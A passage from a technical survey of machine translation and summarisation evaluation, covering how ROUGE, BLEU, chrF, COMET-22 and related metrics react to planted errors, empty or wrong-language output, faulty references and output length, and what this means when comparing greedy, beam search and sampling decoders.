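Most researchers use LLM judges without references, which avoids the problem of poor ones. In *G-Eval* (2023), Liu, Iter and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of each quality and had it rate SummEval's summaries. The average Spearman correlation (Pearson's correlation applied to ranks) with the experts was 0.51 on single summaries, compared with about 0.2 for ROUGE. GPT-4 is now several generations old. The researchers also warned that such judges may favour text written by language models. This bias matters less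 when comparing two decoders on one model than when comparing a model with a person, unless the judge also prefers the more predictable of two wordings, which would favour beam search.

### COMET for summaries

COMET's design can also be applied to summaries, since it needs only a source, a candidate and a reference. In *From COMET to COMES* (2022), Krubiński and Pecina found that a COMET model trained only on translations predicted human ratings of summaries surprisingly well. They then trained COMES, a version for summaries, first on ratings of translations and then on ratings of summaries. They tested it on several collections that covered different qualities, subjects and languages.

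COMET-22 was not trained to rate summaries, which, unlike translations, should leave out most of the source. The CNN articles in the standard collection average 760 words and their reference summaries 46, according to Goyal and colleagues. A network that has learned to treat missing content as an error could penalise a summary for being short. COMET-22 is also built on XLM-R, an encoder that accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. For an average CNN article, it would have to compute its score without the end of the text, and could not distinguish a fact in the last paragraphs from an invented one unless the reference also mentioned it.

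## Tests with planted errors and faulty references

Agreement with human raters averages over whatever errors the rated texts contain, so researchers test how a metric handles a particular fault by planting it in a text and checking whether the score falls. COMET-22 gives an empty translation about a third of the full score and deducts surprisingly little for output in a wrong but closely related language. Lexical metrics penalise both faults much more heavily, but they penalise a wrong name or an added "never" no more than a harmless synonym.

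### How the tests work

A typical test item has a source sentence, a reference and two candidates, only one of which contains the planted error. The metric passes if it scores the other candidate higher. One item in *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022), a large collection of such tests, has the reference "I hated every bit of school!" The correct candidate has "loathed" instead of "hated", and the faulty one has "loved". ROUGE-1 would fail this item, because each candidate matches five of the six words and both score 0.83. Other tests keep the candidate unchanged and introduce faults into the reference.

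These tests show how far a metric overrates a text with a given fault, but comparing decoders also requires knowing how often each one produces that fault. If the fault occurs in a share $f$ of a decoder's outputs, and the metric overrates each of them by $b$, the decoder's average score is too high by $f \times b$. Planted errors can be used to estimate $b$, but $f$ has to be measured on the decoder's real output.

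Pass rates also depend on how people chose the examples. WMT asks contributors of challenge sets for examples that current metrics do not evaluate well, so metrics should do worse on them than on ordinary translations. Amrhein and colleagues did not remove items that were easy for metrics, but they chose which kinds of error to include.

### Empty and scrambled translations

Zouhar and colleagues scored a file of empty lines as if it were a system's output. COMET-22 gave the lines an average score of 0.335 for English–German and 0.392 for English–Chinese. Under the DA guidelines, an empty line should score 0 because it preserves no meaning. COMET-22 probably scored them higher because its training data contained no empty translations rated 0. The scores also varied with the source sentence, although every candidate was empty.

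For German–English, empty lines averaged 0.353, higher than the 0.334 for fluent but unrelated English sentences. Shuffling the words of the unrelated sentences lowered the English–German average from 0.373 to 0.244, but the English–Chinese average only from 0.434 to 0.419.

Real translations rarely scored below an empty line. Across eight language pairs, 21 of 12,861 translations by one commercial system did. COMETKiwi gave empty output higher scores when the target language was English, with an average of 0.537 for German–English, where 8 of 550 real translations scored lower. Even so, an empty candidate would seldom rank first in QE reranking against reasonable alternatives.

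Empty outputs are harder to notice in an average. The same commercial system scored 0.837 for English–German. If one percent of its outputs were empty, COMET-22 would give it about 0.832, and counting each empty output as 0 would give 0.829. The difference of 0.003 is $f \times b$, where $f = 0.01$ is the share of empty outputs and $b = 0.335$ is COMET-22's score for them. Many differences between decoders are also small.

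### Output in the wrong language

In another test, Zouhar and colleagues took one system's translations of the same English texts into three languages and swapped them. These are the average COMET-22 scores:

| Output | English–Russian | English–Ukrainian | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Russian instead | – | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Ukrainian instead | 0.797 | – | 0.644 |
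| Chinese instead | 0.536 | 0.540 | – |
| Unrelated sentences in the correct language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty lines | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

A system that always wrote Russian instead of Ukrainian would lose only 0.025 points on COMET-22. If a decoder did this in a tenth of its outputs, its average would fall by about 0.0025, probably too little to reveal the error. COMET-22's multilingual encoder tends to give similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning, whatever their language. This helps the metric compare a translation with its source, but it also makes the language of the translation hard to detect.

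No fixed cut-off on the COMET scale can reliably separate such outputs from acceptable ones, because the scale depends on the training data. In the retraining experiment described earlier, the same test translations averaged 0.751 when the training data left out the highest-rated quarter of English–Chinese translations, and 0.789 when it left out the lowest-rated quarter. This 0.038 difference is larger than the penalty for writing Russian instead of Ukrainian.

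### Planted mistranslations

ACES contains 36,476 items in 146 language pairs, covering 68 kinds of error. Many of the items were generated automatically. For an addition error, a program deleted a phrase from a source sentence and its reference. A translation of the shortened source then served as the correct candidate, and a translation of the full source as the faulty one. In one item about a cruise, the faulty candidate contains the phrase "to interesting cities on the Danube", although the shortened source doesn't mention the cities.

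Amrhein and colleagues report a version of Kendall's τ that counts ties as failures. Converted into the average percentage of items passed, some of their results are:

| Planted error | BLEU | chrF | COMET-20 | COMET-22 ensemble | COMETKiwi ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 72 | 89 | 90 | 90 | 92 |
| Addition | 87 | 82 | 72 | 67 | 68 |
| Mistranslation | 35 | 57 | 67 | 77 | 80 |
| Too specific a word | 8 | 15 | 66 | 85 | 87 |
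| Error of real-world knowledge | 12 | 35 | 63 | 79 | 79 |
| Wrong language | 83 | 85 | 52 | 34 | 32 |

The two ensembles are the WMT22 contest entries. The released COMET-22 was not among the metrics tested, but it is a single estimator, so it may be closer to COMET-20 than to the ensembles.

The learned metrics did much better than the lexical ones when the error changed the meaning of a word, but the very low figures for BLEU and chrF partly reflect the design of the test. A program planted overly specific words, such as "BMW" for "car", by replacing one noun in the reference. The faulty candidate therefore matched the reference almost everywhere, while the correct one could differ from it in several places, so a lexical metric is bound to fail most of these items.

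The design also explains why the ensembles did worse than chance on wrong-language text. The correct candidate was a machine translation, say into Spanish, and the faulty one was a professional translation into a similar language, such as Catalan. A metric that measured only how well a translation conveyed the meaning would often score the professional translation higher.

Additions are more relevant to decoders, since a decoder can easily produce a plausible phrase that has no basis in the source. The COMET-22 ensemble failed a third of the addition items, and chrF did better. Mistranslations that the researchers classed as hallucinations were also difficult for COMET. COMET-20 passed 51 percent of them, about the rate expected by chance, and the COMET-22 ensemble passed 73 percent.

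Some items can only be solved with the source. In one, the German source says that the manager fired "die Bäckerin", a female baker, while the English reference has only "the baker", which fits both candidates, "the female baker" and "the male baker". Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025) ran ACES on 47 metrics from 2022 and 2023 and concluded in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* that most metrics tend to disregard information in the source. No metric was best on every kind of error, and the same was often true on DEMETR, a set of 31,000 items that people had checked individually.

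Moghe and colleagues also tested LLM judges from three model families, and these judges did worse than metrics that count shared words. The models are several generations older than the judges that led the WMT rankings in 2025 and 2026, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

### The WMT25 challenge sets

Lavie and colleagues describe four challenge sets from 2025, three of which use planted faults or corner cases. CoDrift contains translations that start faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. The drift varies in length and in how close it stays to the topic. COMETKiwi and MetricX, both commonly used for QE reranking, often gave such translations high scores.

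GAMBIT+ tests metrics for gender bias. Its source texts mention an occupation without giving the person's gender, and each has a masculine and a feminine translation that are otherwise the same. An unbiased metric should score the two about equally, but every metric in the analysis showed a statistically significant difference, usually in favour of the masculine version. The preference often reversed for jobs such as nursing and cleaning. If one decoder chose masculine forms more often than another, this bias could affect their relative scores.

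*MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) tested metrics on the output of Japanese–Chinese translation models saved at early stages of training, when they still produced repetitive nonsense. COMETKiwi and MetricX-25 had some difficulty ranking the worst of these models. UvA-MT, a probability-based metric, scored the worst one about as highly as the good systems entered at WMT. Repetitive text can be very probable, so a metric based on probability might also overrate the loops that beam search sometimes produces.

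Knowles and colleagues also tested metrics on non-empty translations of an empty source. Two reference-free metrics, UvA-MT and Polycand-2, gave higher scores to longer translations. Some full sentences paired with an empty source scored near the middle of the range for real WMT output. These results are a cause for concern, but the test had only ten examples of each length, too few to measure the problem reliably.

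The fourth set, SSA-MTE, consists of ordinary translations with human ratings in 11 language pairs involving African languages. Most metrics' Spearman correlations with the ratings were below 0.4, and chrF did about as well as MetricX-25.

### Planted errors and ROUGE

The effect of a planted error on ROUGE follows from its formula, so a worked example is as informative as an experiment. Suppose the reference summary is "the mayor of Leeds opened the new library on Friday". These are the F1 scores of five invented candidates:

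| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation: "the mayor of Leeds never opened the new library on Friday" | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Swapped name: "the mayor of York opened the new library on Friday" | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Unsupported content: "the mayor of Leeds opened the new library on Friday despite angry protests" | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Scrambled: the reference's words in reverse order | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
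| True paraphrase: "a new library in Leeds was opened by its mayor on Friday" | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

ROUGE-2 scores all four faulty candidates below a perfect copy of the reference, and ROUGE-1 does so for all but the scrambled one. A test that used such a copy as the correct candidate would make ROUGE look sensitive to errors. When the true paraphrase is the correct candidate, ROUGE fails on the negation, the swapped name and the unsupported protests, just as it gave the false summary the higher score in the earlier example about the council.

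The size of each drop is also unrelated to the seriousness of the error. The negation lowers ROUGE-1 by only 0.05, half as much as the swapped name, because it adds a word without removing any. In a 60-word summary, one swapped name would lower ROUGE-1 by less than 0.02.

BLEU counts shared word sequences, as ROUGE does, and its results on ACES suggest the same conclusion. It scored the correct translation above the faulty one in 87 percent of the tests with additions but only 35 percent of those with mistranslations.

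ROUGE agrees moderately with experts' consistency ratings on SummEval, which seems to contradict these examples, but the agreement may come largely from differences in how much the systems copied from the source. Decoders on one model may differ little in how much they copy, and ROUGE would then agree less with the consistency ratings.

### Faulty references

Reference-based metrics rely on the reference being correct, but annotators often find errors in it. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that annotators marked at least one error in 19 to 87 percent of reference segments in WMT's MQM campaigns from 2022 to 2024. In all three language pairs of 2024, the best machine translation system scored better than the reference.

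Merely rewording the references seems to do little harm to system rankings. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced the English–German references with versions that people had paraphrased as much as possible, COMET scores dropped sharply, but the ranking of the systems hardly changed, with a Kendall correlation of 0.98 between the old order and the new.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of errors. They took corrected references for 705 English segments in German, Chinese and Korean and damaged them in seven ways. They then scored the same candidate against the clean reference and the damaged one. Three of the eight metrics in the study do not use a reference, so their scores could not change. For three of the others, these are the percentages of segments in which the candidate scored higher with the damaged reference:

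| Change to the reference | chrF | xCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Some words left in English | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Translation into another language | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| Neighbouring sentence instead | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Neighbouring sentence added | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Negation added or removed | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Names swapped | 98 | 27 | 23 |

A metric can have a low percentage and still cope badly with a bad reference. When the reference was in another language, chrF fell by 40 points on average, although the candidate was no worse than before. The test counts this as a success because the score moved in the expected direction. Ideally, the score of a metric that checked the candidate against the source would have barely changed.

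The figures for swapped names need more caution. chrF rose by an average of 43 points with the damaged reference. Replacing correct names with wrong ones cannot cause such a rise unless the damaged reference also shares far more text with the candidate than the clean one does. An example in the paper suggests how this happened. The clean German reference says that "I have" a running time of about four hours, while the version with the swapped name is worded differently. The rise in chrF was also largest (49 points) where the fewest names had changed and smallest (33 points) where the most had. This would make sense if the damaged references came from a text that was closer to the candidates, and each wrong name then removed some of the overlap.

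The 98 percent figure therefore probably reflects a change of wording more than insensitivity to names. The same problem may have inflated the figures for xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL. Even so, both metrics gave a lower average score with swapped names than with the clean reference.

Kim and colleagues also ranked nine translation systems (36 pairs) with clean and damaged references. Swapped names reversed the order of up to 8 pairs for chrF and up to 3 for xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL. References in another language reversed 3 or 4 pairs for the two learned metrics, but at most one for chrF. The other five kinds of damage reversed no more than 2 pairs. Real test sets contain far fewer wrong names than these damaged references. In the three WMT campaigns that recorded name errors separately, the median was about 24 per 1,000 reference segments.

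Kim and colleagues tried to repeat the test with natural errors, but the result was inconclusive. They used WMT's 2024 English–German data, which include two human translations, and scored error-free segments of one against the other. Average chrF was 59.9 when the reference was also error-free and 52.2 when it contained errors. But COMETKiwi scores, which do not depend on the reference, also fell, from 0.963 to 0.895, so the segments with faulty references must have differed in other ways, such as difficulty.

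The study did not include COMET-22. Because COMET-22 also uses the source, it could in principle detect a wrong name in the reference, but no result here shows that it does. When two decoders on the same model are scored against the same faulty reference, much of the scoring error should cancel out in the comparison, unless one decoder's wording is closer to the faulty text.

### Which decoders are likely to produce these faults

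None of these tests compared decoders, so the links between these errors and particular decoders are inferences. The best-supported link is between wide beams and empty or shortened outputs, because very wide beams come closer to exact search, which often returned an empty translation. COMET-22's leniency towards empty lines is therefore likely to matter in comparisons of beam sizes.

Sampling probably raises the risk that the output switches languages. One unlikely token from another language can make further tokens from that language much more probable, so a single draw may change the rest of the output. A higher temperature would make such switches more common, and removing the low-probability tail would make them rarer. Invented phrases and wrong names can arise in the same way, although a model that lacks the relevant knowledge can also produce them under greedy decoding.

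In QE reranking, COMETKiwi has no reference to indicate the intended language, so a candidate in the wrong language could score highest. Among hundreds of samples, even a rare fault will sometimes appear, and the decoder will select it if the metric overrates it enough. A metric's average error on planted faults may therefore understate the harm, because reranking tends to select the candidates that the metric overrates most.

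### Remedies and their limits

Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the score of every empty output to 0 before averaging. This is simple and removes the third of a point that empty outputs undeservedly receive, but it misses outputs that contain only a full stop or break off mid-sentence. Counting outputs that are very short relative to the source would catch more of these cases.

They also recommend running a language identification program and giving 0 to output in an unexpected language. Such programs are least reliable on short texts and closely related languages, the same cases in which COMET-22 lowers the score least. Some text should also stay in the source language. One ACES item counts it as an error to translate the song title "The Toxic Waltz" into German as "Der Toxische Walzer". If the program wrongly flagged one percent of good outputs, the average would fall by more than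 0.008, enough to reverse a close comparison. Reporting the number of flagged outputs for each decoder, and the average with and without them, would make such mistakes visible.

Their third suggestion is to compute BLEU or chrF as a second check. A large drop in chrF that COMET-22 does not share is a good reason to read the outputs, particularly if output in another script or many empty lines could explain it. But chrF also falls when a decoder paraphrases more, and it was poor at identifying the catastrophic Serbian translations in the WMT25 data. It is better at detecting a change across a whole set of outputs than at finding the faulty ones.

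Fluent output with invented content passes all three checks, because it is neither empty nor in the wrong language and may share most of its words with the reference. Combining a reference-based metric with a QE metric did not reliably reveal damaged references either. Kim and colleagues used the gap between the two scores. This worked fairly well for neighbouring sentences and leftover English words, but for swapped names it was no better than chance with xCOMET-XXL.

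Metrics that mark errors could point readers to invented content, but they still miss most of the errors that people mark. Lavie and colleagues report that the best automatic entry in the WMT25 test of error marking had an average F1 score of 13 percent, which measures overlap with human annotations. A second human annotator scored 47 percent, averaged over 14 of the 16 language pairs. Comparing a sample of each decoder's outputs with the source remains the more dependable way to check names, numbers and added claims.

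## Comparing greedy, beam and sampling decoders

Greedy decoding, beam search and plain sampling choose a text without using a metric. One of them can still score higher for reasons other than quality, such as the length of its outputs or their predictable wording. In *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) ran seven such decoders on one summariser and had people rate the results. ROUGE-L agreed with the raters on all 15 pairs of decoders that were more than 2.6 points apart, but on only two of the six closer pairs.

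### How beam search controls length

Beam search compares texts by the logarithm of their probability, which favours short ones. The usual remedy, length normalisation, divides this number by a power of the text's length $|y|$:

$$s(y) = \frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{|y|^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, there is no length correction, so a five-token translation with a log probability of −4 ranks above a ten-token one with −6. The shorter translation still ranks first with $\alpha = 0.5$, where the scores are −1.79 and −1.90, but the longer one ranks first with $\alpha = 1$, where they are −0.8 and −0.6. Some systems instead add a fixed reward for every word. Others set a minimum length and block the end-of-text token until the output reaches it.

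Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, object that length normalisation and word rewards have no basis in probability theory and often work only for one beam size. According to *A New Approach to Overgenerating and Scoring Abstractive Summaries* (2021), summarisers that use length normalisation may still produce extremely short summaries.

If researchers tune length settings to raise ROUGE, summary length depends partly on the metric. In *Global-aware Beam Search for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2020), beam search with tuned length settings wrote an average of 82.3 tokens per CNN/DailyMail summary, compared with 67.5 in the references and 64.9 from the paper's own decoder. According to the paper, beam search had to lengthen its summaries to score higher.

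### How length moves ROUGE

Suppose a reference has 20 words. A 10-word summary with 8 matches has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.53. A 30-word summary with 14 matches has a precision of 0.47, a recall of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.56. The longer summary scores higher, although it has 20 more words and only 6 more matches.

The reason is easier to see if one writes F1 in terms of the number of matches $M$, the reference length $m$ and the candidate length $n$:

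$$F1 = \frac{2M}{m+n}$$

Extra words raise F1 when the fraction of them that match the reference is more than half the current F1. In the example, that threshold is 0.27 and the fraction is 0.30. Many of these matches are common words such as "the" and "of". As a summary grows, fewer reference words remain unmatched, so the match rate falls and F1 eventually declines.

Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, found this rise and fall on CNN/DailyMail. When they varied the length of four systems' summaries, no system's score improved beyond about 100 words. The 16 systems they then compared averaged between 43 and 85 words per summary, a range in which longer summaries usually score higher. Over that range, the ROUGE-1 score of a program that picked sentences at random rose from 24.5 to 29.6, a gain of about ten times a new summariser's usual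 lead over its predecessor.

Their correction divides a system's F1 by the F1 of the random program at the same average length. It reverses some comparisons:

| System | Average words | ROUGE-1 | Random program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 85 | 40.1 | 29.6 | 1.35 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage | 62 | 39.2 | 28.0 | 1.40 |
| Sentence extractor | 82 | 40.9 | 29.6 | 1.38 |
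| Same extractor, sentences compressed | 43 | 36.2 | 24.5 | 1.47 |

Compressing the extracted sentences lowered ROUGE-1 by 4.7 points but raised the corrected score. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the correction could overcompensate, because a short summary can more easily beat an equally short random one by a large ratio. They did not test whether corrected scores match human ratings better.

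Length affects human ratings too. In a small study by the same researchers, people rated how well the opening sentences of news articles, cut off at different lengths, captured the key points. The average rating rose from 4.13 out of 7 with a 50-word limit to 5.22 with a 110-word limit. ROUGE and human ratings of content may therefore agree partly because both tend to be higher for longer summaries. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes one remedy, asking raters to judge how well each summary used its own length. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other 200, raters were to judge them as if the writers had been given budgets of 100 and 200 tokens.

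ROUGE scores also vary with summary length for current language models. In *Considering Length Diversity in Retrieval-Augmented Summarization* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo received example summaries of a chosen length and imitated them. Its summaries averaged 10.6 words and scored 75.5 on ROUGE-1 with 10-word examples, but averaged 16.3 words and scored 67.7 with 20-word examples. Llama 2 showed the same pattern, also scoring highest with 10-word examples. A decoder that only made summaries about six words longer could lower ROUGE-1 by as much.

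### Wide beams and empty translations

Beam search with a moderate beam width usually raised the scores of early neural translation models. In *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017), BLEU rose from 20.7 with greedy decoding to 21.6 with a beam of three. Much wider beams lowered BLEU again, and this drop is the "curse" in the title of *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018).

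Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested a range of beam widths on eight language pairs. The best width varied from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. With length normalisation, the best width was between 30 and 50 in almost all cases, but BLEU still fell at larger widths, mainly because the translations became shorter. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, found that increasing the width from 10 to 1,000 on Russian–English lowered BLEU by over 20 points. At a width of 1,000, 37.3 percent of the outputs were empty. Adding a tuned reward for each word recovered 22 points.

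Stahlberg and Byrne searched for the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. An exact search is feasible because adding a token can only lower a text's probability. Once the program has found one complete translation, it can drop every unfinished one that is already less probable.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Missed the most probable translation | Empty outputs |
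|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For source sentences of more than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was almost always the empty one. Ruling out very short outputs still left many translations at 30 to 50 percent of the source length. When the researchers forced exact search to write as many tokens as beam search had, both scored 37.0 BLEU on the part of the test set they used, so nearly all the loss in quality came from length.

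An empty translation is clearly bad even without human ratings, so the collapse in BLEU was correct here. COMET-22 would understate the failure, because it gives an empty line about a third of the full score. Smaller drops are harder to interpret, because BLEU's brevity penalty multiplies the score by $e^{1 - 1/\rho}$ when the output is only $\rho$ times as long as the reference. On the same part of the test set, widening the beam from 10 to 30 reduced the length ratio from 1.00 to 0.98 and BLEU from 37.0 to 36.7. At a ratio of 0.98, the penalty removes about 0.7 points, more than the whole drop, so these scores are not evidence that widening the beam led to worse word choices.

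Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* that wide beams also produced more untranslated copies of the source sentence, because the training data contained such copies. On English–French, the rate rose from 2.6 percent with greedy decoding to 3.5 percent with a beam of 20. COMET-22 penalises some other output in the wrong language too little, and may do the same with these copies.

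Production systems still mostly use beams of 4 to 10, according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026). In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) tested whether one width suits every language by translating 997 English sentences into 124 languages with NLLB-200, at widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7. Roughly half of the languages benefited from the widest beam, as measured by chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. They chose chrF++ over COMET because learned metrics are unreliable for languages with little data. They did not collect human ratings.

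They also analysed what predicted the gains across seven source languages and 52 target languages. Other things being equal, target languages with little text on the web gained more in model probability from a wider beam but less in chrF++, which measures overlap with the reference.

### One reference against varied output

Suppose a sentence has three equally good translations, which translators choose with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a model has learned exactly these probabilities. A decoder that finds the most probable text always writes the first translation, which matches a single reference half the time. Sampling writes each translation in proportion to its probability, so it matches the reference with probability

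$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$$

On a metric that counted only exact matches, the decoder that always picks the most probable translation would score 0.50 and sampling would score 0.38, although every output is equally good. With a perfect model, sampling's expected score on such a metric is the sum of the squared probabilities, which can never exceed the largest probability, so sampling can at best tie. ROUGE and BLEU also count partial matches, which usually narrows the gap but doesn't remove it. A learned metric narrows it further if it scores the other translations as paraphrases of the reference.

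Human translations can test this bias, because people also write less predictably than beam search. Freitag and colleagues had professionals rate a human translation and beam search output in four language directions, and the human translation scored better in all four. chrF scored beam search higher in three of them. COMET's 2020 version did so only in German–English, where the raters' scores were fairly close. On English–German, beam search had a BLEU of 37.1 and the human translation 31.5, although the human translation had less than half as many error points (0.55 against 1.36).

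Sampling also makes a score noisier, because each run of the same sampler produces different texts and so a different average. Suppose that repeated samples for one article vary in ROUGE-L with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure). With one sample for each of 1,000 articles, the average has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{1000} = 0.32$, and the difference between two samplers' averages has a standard error of 0.45. A half-point lead could easily reverse in the next run. Five samples per article would reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.20. Greedy decoding and beam search normally produce the same text every time, so they don't have this noise.

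### Seven decoders with human ratings

The study by Wiher and colleagues is particularly useful because people rated the same decoders' summaries. It used BART, a neural summariser, to summarise CNN/DailyMail articles. The study sampled 200 summaries from each decoder, and five people rated each summary's quality and accuracy on an eight-point scale. Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens, with $k = 30$ in this study. Diverse beam search favours candidates that differ from one another. This comparison omits the study's MBR decoder because that decoder used a metric to choose its output.

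| Decoder | Human rating | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 5 | 5.24 | 31.1 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 5.18 | 30.7 |
| Diverse beam search | 5.12 | 31.5 |
| Top-k sampling | 4.28 | 26.0 |
| Nucleus sampling | 3.98 | 25.5 |
| Greedy decoding | 3.67 | 28.0 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 1.83 | 18.0 |

ROUGE-L scores and raters' preferences differed on four of the 21 pairs. Two of these were among the three kinds of beam search, which the raters scored almost equally. In the other two, which matter more, greedy decoding scored 2.1 ROUGE-L points higher than top-k sampling and 2.5 higher than nucleus sampling, but raters preferred both sampling methods. One would expect errors in this direction if a single reference favours predictable wording. Length may also have contributed, since the researchers did not match it across decoders.

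The translation experiments used BLEU and COMET but no human ratings, because earlier work had found crowd workers' ratings too variable to improve on automatic metrics. The beam searches and greedy decoding scored well above sampling on both metrics, but the size of the gap differed. On English–German, nucleus sampling's BLEU score was about halfway between those of beam search and unrestricted sampling (30.0, against 42.7 and 15.6). Its COMET score was only a tenth of the way down from beam search (0.481, against 0.622 and −0.832, on the older scale without fixed limits). Different wording could explain much of the larger drop in BLEU, but without human ratings we can't tell which metric was more accurate. Length is a less likely explanation, because only unrestricted sampling produced translations of noticeably different length.

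COMET did not separate greedy decoding from beam search. The difference was 0.009 on English–German and 0.013 on German–English, and neither was statistically significant.

In story writing, raters preferred sampling to greedy decoding and beam search, which fell into repetitive loops in about 90 percent or more of stories. Fewer than 1 percent of the summaries and translations had such loops.

### Decoders on larger language models

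*A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 decoders on Llama 2, in its base version and in the chat version trained to follow instructions. It measured ROUGE-L for the 7-billion-parameter models on 1,000 articles from each of two collections, one of which, XSum, consists of BBC articles.

| Decoder | XSum, base | XSum, chat | CNN/DailyMail, base | CNN/DailyMail, chat |
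|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.2 | 16.4 | 23.4 | 22.6 |
| Beam search | 21.9 | 17.0 | 20.7 | 23.7 |
| Temperature sampling | 27.1 | 16.5 | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| Nucleus sampling | 22.3 | 16.4 | 20.5 | 22.7 |
| Top-k sampling | 22.1 | 16.3 | 20.9 | 22.0 |

On XSum, beam search scored 5.3 ROUGE-L points lower than greedy decoding for the base model and 0.5 points higher for the chat model. ROUGE-L alone can't be used to tell whether the base model's beam search summaries were worse or just a different length. The study used only automatic measures for summarisation and translation, so there are no human ratings to help distinguish these explanations.

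On translation, which Shi and colleagues tested only with the base model, the predictable decoders again had higher BLEU scores. For German–English, BLEU was 30.1 with beam search, 28.8 with greedy decoding and 22.7 with nucleus sampling. Temperature sampling scored 28.6, close to greedy decoding, largely because the researchers used the best setting for each dataset. The best temperature was often 0.1 or 0.2, at which sampling nearly always picks the most probable token. The narrowest nucleus they tried was 0.8, which allows far more randomness. The scores therefore partly reflect how much randomness each method allowed.

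Choosing the best setting also favours decoders with more settings to try, such as temperature sampling, which had nine, over greedy decoding, which had none. If all nine settings were equally good and each score had a standard error of 0.3 points, the highest score would be almost half a point too high on average.

The choice of decoder mattered less for the chat model on most tasks. Shi and colleagues partly attribute this to the model's greater confidence. It concentrated probability on fewer tokens, which left decoders fewer alternatives to choose from. On XSum, the five chat results in the table are within 0.7 points of one another. ROUGE is unreliable for differences this small, even before accounting for length and sampling noise.

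### Epsilon sampling and the other samplers

Freitag and colleagues provide expert ratings of different sampling methods, but only after BLEURT had chosen one of 1,024 samples for each sentence. Epsilon sampling at a temperature of 1 had the best MQM score of the six sampling variants in all four language directions. The 2020 version of COMET also ranked it first in three directions, once in a tie. For English–Chinese, COMET ranked it fifth, although its MQM score of 3.61 was clearly better than the next best, 3.97.

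We can't tell from these results which sampler produces the best single translation, because a sampler that usually produces poor translations can still do well in such a test if a few of its 1,024 samples are excellent and BLEURT selects them.

### Which gaps to trust

If two decoders use the same model and produce outputs of similar length, a large gap in their scores remains good evidence that the higher-scoring one produces better text. For example, unrestricted sampling scored far below the other decoders on ROUGE-L, and human raters also judged its output to be worse.

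The direction of a gap in scores matters as well as its size. A two-point ROUGE lead for nucleus sampling over greedy decoding is more convincing than the reverse, because using a single reference puts sampling at a disadvantage and may account for all of a two-point lead for greedy decoding. Similarly, among summaries of fewer than about 100 words, a win for the decoder with shorter outputs is stronger evidence than a win for the one with longer outputs.

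Automatic scores cannot show which decoder is better when the results are close, as with greedy decoding and beam search on COMET or two beam widths on ROUGE. They also cannot rank a sampler against beam search when the sampler scores much lower on BLEU but only slightly lower on COMET, because the two metrics penalise the different wording by different amounts. Both comparisons require human ratings of the same outputs.

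Length is the easiest of these problems to fix. Researchers can adjust the length penalty until both decoders produce the same average number of words, or score each decoder at several lengths and compare the curves. If one decoder scores higher at every length, its lead doesn't depend on output length.

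## Experiments in which the metric chooses the output

Because the metric chooses the output in MBR decoding and QE reranking, its mistakes affect the text as well as the score. Evaluating that text with the same metric, or a similar one, overrates it. When Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) chose English–Chinese translations with COMET-22 in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, the COMET-22 score rose by 1.2 points out of 100 but chrF fell by 3.5. Automatic scores alone can't show how much of such a gain is a real improvement in quality.

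### MBR decoding and QE reranking

MBR decoding has no reference when it chooses an output, so it uses the model's other samples as stand-ins, called pseudo-references. From $N$ samples $y_1, \dots, y_N$ it keeps the one with the highest average utility against the others:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y_i} \; \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} u(y_i, y_j)$$

Here $u$ is the utility metric, such as ROUGE, BLEURT or COMET (which also takes the source). Suppose a summariser samples three one-line summaries and the utility metric is ROUGE-1:

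| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "the council rejected the budget" | – | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| B: "the council rejected the new budget" | 0.91 | – | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| C: "the council approved a new budget" | 0.55 | 0.67 | – | 0.61 |

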